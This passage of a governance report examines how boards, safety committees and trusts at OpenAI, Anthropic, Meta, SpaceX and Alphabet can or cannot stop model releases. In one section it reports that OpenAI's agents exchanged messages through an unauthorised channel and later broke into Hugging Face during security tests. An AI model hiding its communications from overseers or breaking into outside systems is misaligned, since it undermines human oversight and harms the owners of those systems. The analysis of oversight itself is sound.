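The directors' accounts agree that they distrusted Altman. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. Sutskever's memo also complained of lying. Murati had wanted Altman reinstated in 2023, but she testified that he told people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

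The board's distrust of Altman is harder to separate from safety than WilmerHale's summary suggests. Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. One disputed episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced 11 days before the dismissal. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed releases. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought the model had to go through that review.

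The evidence for that accusation is thin. Sutskever heard it from Murati and never asked Kwon. In his deposition he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one, though he had believed at the time that he knew. At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about a stronger version of the claim, that Altman released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume.

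These accounts are compatible if the directors fired Altman for dishonesty and some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety reviews. None of them describes a board that examined a model, judged it too dangerous and found that Altman wanted to release it anyway. The directors' problem extended to every model, because most of what they knew about any of them came from Altman, whom they no longer believed. If the dispute had been only about GPT-4 Turbo, they could have ordered a review of that model and kept him as chief executive.

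People on both sides criticized the board's process. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, thought the directors had rushed it because they were inexperienced. His memo had suggested people they could speak to, but he did not know of anyone following up. WilmerHale also found that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it. Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

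WilmerHale saw far more documents than any other outsider, but it was working for a committee of the board that had replaced Altman's opponents, and OpenAI never published the full report. The trial witnesses had interests too. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both are reasons to be cautious about the doubts he expressed over his own memo, since those doubts helped OpenAI. They are weaker reasons to question his testimony that he had thought Altman should be fired, which did not help the company.

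### What the board was promised in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework 27 days after Altman's return. In that version, OpenAI made the chief executive or a delegate the default decision-maker, and gave the board the option to overrule. "Where necessary", the directors could reverse a decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI has kept that sentence almost word for word. It has changed what the directors receive beforehand:

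| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to reverse | Board, "where necessary" | Same |
| Regular reporting | Monthly risk report to the board | None specified |
| Cases from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Chair sends each case to the chief executive and shares it with the board | Recommendations go to the chief executive |
| Documents | Board receives them without having to ask | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require them |
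| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Rule for release | Remaining risk must be "medium" or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI described the governance section as a clarification in the list of changes attached to the 2025 version, and did not mention that it had removed the monthly report. Directors may still get such reports in practice, but the framework no longer entitles them to any. If they have to ask for information, they must first suspect that something is wrong.

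The earlier arrangement also had weaknesses. The SAG's chair or the chief executive could change how often the monthly report appeared. The people who chose what went into the reports worked for the chief executive, which would not have reassured McCauley. Even so, sending the directors a copy of every case would have made it much harder to keep a disagreement from them. If the SAG recommended holding back a model and the chief executive released it, the directors would have had a copy of the recommendation.

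Under the old release rule, a director could also check whether the company had complied by comparing a model's rating with "medium". OpenAI had good reason to replace those ratings, which depended on unreliable tests. But a director who wants to reverse a release now has to argue that the safeguards are insufficient, and the executive who has already judged them sufficient has more staff to make the case.

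The 2025 framework gives the committee information but gives the full board the power to reverse decisions, so the committee's members would have to persuade colleagues who had seen less. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release itself. Altman has been a director again since March 2024. In May 2026 the non-profit's board had eight members including him, so if a reversal required a majority of the whole board and he opposed it, five of the other seven would have had to vote for it.

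### When the directors find out

The board's right to reverse a decision is most useful in the days before a release, but the directors may not know about the decision by then. Toner said in the same podcast interview that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter after its launch in November 2022. OpenAI's staff had not expected ChatGPT to become important, so they may not have thought to tell the board. That would still be a problem, because a company that misjudges a model's importance is also likely to misjudge whether the directors need to hear about it.

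A monthly report alone would not have fixed this. If a chief executive approves a release at a random point in the month, the directors wait about 15 days on average for the next report, and up to a month. OpenAI squeezed its main risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week, less than that average wait. The 2023 version's promise to send the directors a copy of each SAG case was therefore more useful, since the copy could reach them before the chief executive decided. But this worked only if the SAG had a case to send, and the chief executive could decide without the group.

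After a release, the board can still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But switching off a model doesn't recover what people have already got from it. An attacker keeps the working exploit or laboratory instructions, and a competitor keeps any answers it collected to train its own model. Reversal also becomes more expensive, because cancelling a launch loses the company future sales, while withdrawing the model a month later means breaking contracts with customers who have built products on it. Directors who were unsure before the launch will then find it easier to leave the model available.

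Reversing a decision about training or internal use is simpler in one respect, because no customers depend on it. But the directors are even less likely to hear of such a decision, because there is no launch to read about.

OpenAI's board is not known to have used its right to reverse the chief executive's decisions since December 2023. Ray's account of the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, includes no reversal by the directors. Stokel-Walker, looking back three years after the crisis, makes the general point that having a legal right to intervene is different from intervening. The right may still have had an effect. A chief executive might drop a plan after a director raised doubts in private, and outsiders would see only a delay or nothing at all.

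### A smaller power than dismissal

The main argument for a narrow reversal right is that directors can use it without causing another crisis like the one in November 2023. They need to show only that one model's safeguards are inadequate, which is much easier than showing that the chief executive is untrustworthy. Employees keep the leader they want and nearly all the value of their shares. The order can also be temporary, which limits the harm if the board is wrong. The directors who fired Altman had no such option. A board that is unsure about a model could require three more weeks of testing, and if the tests went well, the company would have lost three weeks of sales.

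OpenAI's framework sets no penalty for a chief executive who goes ahead with a release after the board has reversed it. The directors could give instructions to another executive or go to court, but the sanction within their own control is dismissal. In November 2023, staff forced the board to back down within five days of dismissing the chief executive. If he believes they would do so again, he can treat a reversal as advice, and directors who expect this have little reason to order one. On this reasoning, the board's right to reverse a release is only as strong as its power to dismiss the chief executive.

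Employees and investors also have more to lose now from a fight over OpenAI's leadership. The company was worth $852 billion by May 2026, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that the crisis interrupted.

The objection is strong, but it assumes that staff would respond to a second dismissal as they did to the first. In 2023 a popular leader lost his job and nobody explained why. If a chief executive released a model against a written order from the board, the directors could explain his dismissal by publishing the order, the safety evidence and the date of the release, without relying on anyone's private screenshots. Some of the 747 people who signed in support of Altman might well take the board's side, particularly those who work on safety. Others would probably still put their financial interests first, so a chief executive could not be sure who would win, and that uncertainty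 might be enough to make him comply.

A chief executive who disliked a reversal would be unlikely to defy it openly. They could appear to comply while releasing a slightly altered model and arguing that the order did not cover it, or while offering the original to several thousand customers and calling the release limited. The board would have to know enough about the technology to recognise what had happened. After Altman's return, some staff doubted that OpenAI's board did. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Nadella had proposed mostly general business leaders for the board because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

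Reversing a chief executive's decision also requires someone willing to shut off access to the model, and someone willing to run the company if the chief executive refuses and the board dismisses him. OpenAI's directors in November 2023 appointed two replacements in three days, but one campaigned for Altman's return and the other threatened to quit.

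## Board committees and trustees that can stop a release

OpenAI's full board needs a majority to reverse Sam Altman's decisions, but it has given the few directors on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a separate power to halt a release. Anthropic also has a board committee for safety, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose main power is to choose directors.

### How OpenAI's committee separated from Altman

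OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee, so he was helping to oversee decisions that he had the authority to make. Five senior employees also had seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
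|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Altman a member | Yes | No | No |
| Power over a release | Advise the full board | Delay it until safety concerns are addressed | Halt it, even if it passes the company's risk thresholds |
| Source of the power | The board | The board | The board, backed by agreements with two attorneys general |

Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. The other members named in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI did not explain why Altman had left, and a spokesperson declined to comment for Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* in April 2025. By then, only two of the five employees on the original committee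 still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to delay a release rests on a company announcement. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* restated that power in February 2025, but the decision rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published two months later, omit it. OpenAI had also promised in September 2024 that the SSC would approve a new safety framework for launches. If OpenAI meant the Preparedness Framework, it did not keep that role for the committee, because the 2025 version gives the chief executive the final say on changes.

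### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure its business in 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit stop overseeing the business. After both states objected, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stayed with the foundation.

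Under paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order added safeguards and can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do either even when a model falls within the company's own risk limits, so Altman can't overcome an objection by pointing out that the model passed its tests.

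Paragraph 9 goes further by providing for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. For any release that needs this approval, the committee would have a veto, not just a power to halt. California and OpenAI described the approval right as existing practice, which suggests that the SSC was already signing off on some decisions. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions need approval.

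It is also unclear whether the SSC could stop a training run. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and it could argue that a pause in training is a safety measure. But the strongest step that paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release. The unpublished contract might settle the question. The answer matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

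The agreements also require the company's directors, on safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, considers this the most important concession. The duty is much stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. But a director could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue from a release to carry out its mission.

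### Whether Anthropic's trust or committee can block a model

The law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to put the public good ahead of profit, but doesn't make them answer to the public if they choose profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust (LTBT) to fill this gap. The trust has places for five trustees, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in general votes, in which the founders have 50.1% of the voting power.

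According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's shares carry no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally. The trustees therefore can't order the company to hold back a model. They could appoint directors willing to hold it back, or remove directors who refused, but the board would still have to vote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a direct veto only over a Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

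The trust's majority on the board was also weaker in practice than four seats out of seven suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on 7 October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a release. This was before Anthropic's stock market listing, and filling the seat would restore the trust's majority.

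Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which "helps oversee" the safety and security of models, according to Sharma's account of the share filing. That role falls well short of the power to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for leaving release decisions to the board. So neither the trust nor the committee appears to have standing power to block a single release, while OpenAI's committee does.

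The trustees have more influence over outside review, because they can request a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much is missing, so the trustees could force a review that both officers opposed.

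This power became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with the company, which would embarrass executives who had ignored a serious risk. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the reviewers or follow their advice.

### Information and time before a launch

A committee can use its power well only if it learns about a danger early enough, understands it, and is independent enough to object. It also needs some way to make the company obey.

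OpenAI's agreements give Kolter good access to information, at least formally. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything that its directors regularly receive, along with anything extra they get about safety and security. But he has no automatic right to hear about a problem that executives don't report to the directors.

Mira Murati's testimony in May 2026 shows how a model can bypass a review body. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony is stronger evidence than Ilya Sutskever's memo, which relied on what she had told him. The case involved a different body and predates the SSC, but any committee that relies on executives to send it models has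 the same weakness.

The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar problem in 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July after an internal server crashed, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation. But a committee that hears mainly about major launches may learn of a dangerous test too late to stop it.

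Anthropic's trustees receive regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. They also have a broad right to request information, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as lawyers for the company. Under the original arrangement, Anthropic could refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Those exceptions are fairly narrow, so the trustees probably have enough access if they know what to look for.

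Timing is a bigger problem for the trustees, because they receive each Risk Report only after the two officers have approved it. If Anthropic released a model one month after a report, the next report might not appear for another two to five months. Anthropic might have to publish a separate analysis in the meantime, but it doesn't promise to give the trustees that analysis in advance. The original trust arrangement entitled them to advance notice of certain major actions by the board, but that requirement may not cover a release approved by two officers.

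OpenAI's SSC is better placed, because company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases. Kolter has referred to a "final review", which suggests that at least some models reach the committee before launch. OpenAI has not published a minimum period for this review. If the directors get the results two days before an announced launch, a reasonable question may force a delay, so they may hesitate to ask it.

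### Expertise and staff

OpenAI appointed Kolter partly for his research on making AI systems more robust and testing them automatically. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, who led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models with human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and worked on testing frontier models for the American government. Both men are highly qualified to challenge an executive's reading of a safety test.

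But both men serve part-time, and the company's safety staff work for the executives whose decisions the SSC reviews. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had its own staff to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", a description that leaves out the foundation's most important safety role.

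The foundation could address this because the California Attorney General's agreement requires the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees might still be reluctant to contradict their managers, so the SSC would be better off with a few analysts whose careers don't depend on the company.

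Anthropic's trustees have a different mix of skills. Richard Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, according to Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. People with such backgrounds may be well suited to judging whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but they are less likely to spot a flaw in a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's power to bring in outside reviewers could make up for much of this lack of technical expertise, if the trustees use it before a decision rather than months afterwards.

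### Directors with seats on both sides

The OpenAI Foundation and the company each have a board, but most directors sit on both. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. If the SSC had a dispute with the company, nearly all the directors it would turn to for support would also be responsible for the company's business.

OpenAI increased the overlap between its two boards in July 2026 by adding David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, as Not For Private Gain points out. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

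The attorneys general also required OpenAI to have a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. He joined both boards, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. That arrangement satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version calls for a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

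Christiano doesn't seem likely to approve releases automatically. He has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He has promised that in his government job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. But if the three other members named in 2024 are still on the SSC, he and Kolter have two of its five votes. To win a majority, they would need the vote of at least one director who also sits on the company's board.

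Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business because they have no financial stake in it. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. However, they serve one-year terms and must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. A trustee who raised objections could therefore lose the seat fairly soon if the other trustees preferred someone less likely to object.

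### What happens if the company ignores them

If OpenAI released a model after the SSC had ordered it to stop, the foundation could try to enforce its contract with the company, or replace the company's directors with others who would dismiss Altman. California's attorney general could also take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the two agreed to settle disputes. Their agreement applies only to the two of them, so an employee or customer would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and might also be able to act.

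California's agreement sets no fixed penalty, and customers could be using the model before a judge heard the case. But OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and it must give notice before making material changes to the SSC's authority. The committee's power is much more secure than the board's right to reverse decisions, because Altman could not remove it just by rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

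Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board. They could replace their four directors, but the new directors would then have to confront Amodei, who could appeal to shareholders and staff. Any fight could also extend to the trust itself, because under the 2023 arrangement that Morley and colleagues described, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this power a failsafe for investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this power might leave the trustees unable to do anything shareholders disliked.

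The terms have changed since then, and Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly in October 2026. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, who will get a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Needing the employees' support is a real obstacle, especially at a company that many people joined because of its concern about safety. But founders and employees both own valuable stakes in Anthropic, and at OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board when their shares were at risk.

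Outside shareholders would find it very hard to defend the trust in court. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and throughout the case. The founders' special share and any shares the trustees own are excluded from the calculation. If every other share carried a vote, 10% of a company worth $2 trillion would cost $200 billion. The real cost would be lower because some of Anthropic's business partners hold shares without votes, but few investors could afford it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so nobody who first bought them on the market could qualify before November 2027.

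The trustees, Anthropic and the company that holds the founders' special share can also enforce the agreement. Of these, only the trustees are independent of Anthropic's leaders. A successful lawsuit would make people follow the trust's terms, but it would not make the trustees object to a model they were willing to accept.

### What the committees have delayed

The best evidence that the SSC has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

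Kolter's sworn, first-hand testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. But he was describing his own committee's work in a case in which OpenAI was a defendant. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether safeguards improved as a result. The two formal requests would suggest a demanding committee if they came from ten reviews, but a lenient one if they came from a hundred.

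The lack of resistance is ambiguous too. OpenAI's executives may take the SSC seriously enough to comply at once, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected the company. Executives would find it much harder to accept a request to hold back a flagship model while a rival was launching one.

Neither the trust nor the board's safety committee is known to have caused a delay at Anthropic. They may not have needed to object openly. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer know that the trustees will read their Risk Reports, and might strengthen a safeguard or drop a plan to avoid a dispute. The trustees can also raise doubts in a briefing before anyone makes a formal decision. Similarly, Kolter's requests for data delayed models without any order to stop.

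The same silence would follow if the trustees rarely questioned anything, if they learned about decisions too late to influence them, or if they examined every model carefully and agreed with the officers each time. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos doesn't help show which explanation is right, because the company didn't disclose whether its directors or trustees had influenced it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after Christiano's appointment, but the company's head of safety systems explained the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the SSC had any part in it.

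Comparing what executives proposed with what the company released would be much more informative. If safeguards often became stronger after a committee asked questions, the committee probably had influence even without a formal veto. Its approval would mean little if plans almost never changed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its Safety and Security Committee has delayed models or required safeguards. This would go in the annual report on its mission that the company must publish under the 2025 agreements. Anthropic could similarly publish how often its trustees have requested an outside review and what the company changed afterwards.

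## Founders who control the shareholder vote

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are each chief executive and chairman of their company. Each also controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can replace its directors alone. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei may be able to outmanoeuvre their directors, but neither has enough votes to do this.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

If a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's portion of the votes is

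10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns 13% of the company has about 60% of the votes. The founder has a majority with any stake above one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this example. He owns about 13.4% of the company and controls about 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). His ten-vote shares become one-vote shares if he sells them. He also loses voting power whenever Meta issues new one-vote shares to pay staff or raise money. But the number of shares would have to grow by 47% before his stake fell to one eleventh and he lost his majority. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by issuing shares before that happened.

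A company can issue any number of nonvoting shares without reducing its founder's voting control. If it doubled its share count this way, a founder with 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes would then own 6.5% of the shares but still have 60% of the votes. Meta will introduce nonvoting shares on 19 January 2027, giving every shareholder one for each share they already own. It can then issue more of them to pay for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control. He can sell a fifth of his new shares immediately and keep all his votes.

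Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) states that entities holding 56.1% of the votes approved the change in writing on 20 October, and that the change needed no other shareholder's approval. All of the entities have the Zuckerberg or Chan Zuckerberg name or its initials in their names.

### Why the directors' threat is empty

Suppose Meta's directors think a new model is too dangerous, and they dismiss Zuckerberg because he insists on releasing it. He would still own his shares, so at the next annual meeting, if not sooner, he could elect new directors who would give him his job back. The old directors would have lost their seats and delayed the model by a few months at most. Directors who foresee this have little reason to dismiss him, so he has little reason to fear dismissal.

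Altman needed the backing of employees and Microsoft to get his job back in November 2023. A controlling shareholder doesn't need anybody's.

Meta's last annual meeting shows how little a director needs the support of shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg. One director, John Elkann, kept his seat with 83% of the total vote, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta doesn't publish results by share class, but Zuckerberg owns nearly all the shares that carry ten votes each, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network PRI. If every ten-vote share at the meeting supported the company's nominees, about 56% of the remaining votes were withheld from Elkann.

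Directors can still bargain, resign or speak out. When Zuckerberg asked for the nonvoting shares, Meta had a committee of three directors negotiate with him, and at one point they discussed resigning. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, says he first asked for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package. The committee called this excessive. The final deal gives shareholders one new share for each existing one, and more only if Meta's share price reaches very high targets.

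The directors got much less on control. They proposed terms that would eventually have ended Zuckerberg's special voting power, but he refused, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026). Investors who sued in October allege that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new voting shares that Meta needed to fund its plans. No court has tested those claims yet. The undisputed facts alone suggest that Meta's directors can influence the price of what Zuckerberg wants more easily than they can limit his power.

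### Who approves a model at Meta

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, not Zuckerberg, as the person who decides whether to approve a model, order more tests or require more safeguards. Another section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't approve a model alone. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but the framework gives it no vote on a release and no express right to reverse one.

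Meta is also developing a process for employees to report dangers or breaches of the framework. Their reports will go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, who may have made the decision that worries the employee. Meta doesn't commit in the framework to sending the reports to the board.

Formally, this puts the go/no-go decision below the chief executive. But both officers work for a company that Zuckerberg runs, and Libbey notes that he told an audience in 2025, "I basically don't believe in delegation." If Zuckerberg overruled an officer who had refused to approve a model, the officer could appeal only to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

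### Control at SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic

| Company | Who controls general shareholder votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with 60.6% | The board, but he can replace the directors |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk, with more than 82% at its June 2026 listing | Only Musk, while he holds most of the ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | The board, if the founders accept it |
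| Anthropic | Seven founders acting together, with 50.1% | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose |

Musk has even more protection than Zuckerberg. Before SpaceX's listing, he held 93.6% of its ten-vote Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his voting power at the listing at more than 82%. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes a company rule that only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so the board cannot dismiss him. Fortune (2026) reports that fund overseers who objected pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

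This protection could survive Musk selling most of his stake. Class B shares sold to anyone except Musk become one-vote shares and leave the class. Before the listing, Musk held 93.6% of Class B shares and others held 6.4%. If the others kept theirs, he could sell 93% of his and still hold more than half of the remaining Class B shares.

Boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive even when a founder controls the vote, according to governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. In an emergency, Meta's directors could at least put someone else in charge for a few days or weeks, and that person could hold back a model. SpaceX's directors can't do this, and because Musk controls the company, stock exchange rules don't require most of them to be independent.

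In early 2024, Musk wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which is less control than he later planned to keep at SpaceX. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him describing that share as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned".

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a controlling shareholder, so he faces a threat of dismissal that Zuckerberg and Musk don't. But independent directors who wanted to dismiss him over a dangerous release would need Page and Brin to accept the decision, since the two founders control the shareholder vote and could replace the directors. The effect on safety depends on what the founders want. If they worried mainly about falling behind OpenAI, the threat of dismissal would push Pichai to release models sooner.

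*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the unusual way Anthropic's founders hold their votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. So the one-eleventh threshold doesn't apply, and the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares without losing control. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and those shareholders decide the result. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

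Amodei therefore can't use the 50.1% without other founders. The founders also can't use it to elect the four directors that the trust chooses. If all four seats are filled and those directors agree, they can dismiss him, and he can't simply vote them out. That makes the threat of dismissal more credible than at Meta, although the founders and employees together might still overrule the trust.

### What other shareholders have asked for

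Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. On 27 May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on two about AI, one for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI and one for an assessment of how its chatbots affect data protection. They also voted on two proposals about the voting system. The figures in the last column of this table are upper estimates of support among the one-vote shares, because they are calculated as if every ten-vote share opposed the proposal.

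| Proposal | Votes in favour | Portion of votes for and against | Estimated portion among one-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 504 million | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of chatbots | 328 million | 7% | 21% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 999 million | 20% | 65% |
| Move to one vote per share | 1,313 million | 26% | 85% |

Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat all four proposals. Even if every other vote cast had been in favour, each would have received only about 31% of the vote.

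But the two AI proposals would have failed even if every share had carried one vote, because at least two-thirds of the other investors' votes went against them. These investors were far more interested in their own voting rights than in AI oversight. Some may have thought the proposals were badly written or unnecessary. Neither proposal addressed catastrophic risk or would have given shareholders a say over releases, so the result doesn't show how investors would vote on a stronger safety measure.

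In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders considered a proposal for a report on whether weak oversight could allow governments to use Google's cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. The day before the vote, Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a coalition of more than 40 investors supported the proposal. The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Its members expected the proposal to fail but hoped the publicity would lead to a review even if it did.

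At these companies, such proposals may achieve only publicity, and shareholders could lose even that option. American regulators have proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the rule on shareholder proposals, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026).

### Whether secure founders are more cautious

Meta's management defends the share structure as a way to focus on the long term, according to Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data company. The same argument applies to safety. If delaying a model cut Meta's market value of about $1.5 trillion by a tenth, Zuckerberg would lose about $20 billion on paper, but nobody could dismiss him for it. A chief executive without voting control might lose much less money but also lose their job, and might therefore release the model without delay.

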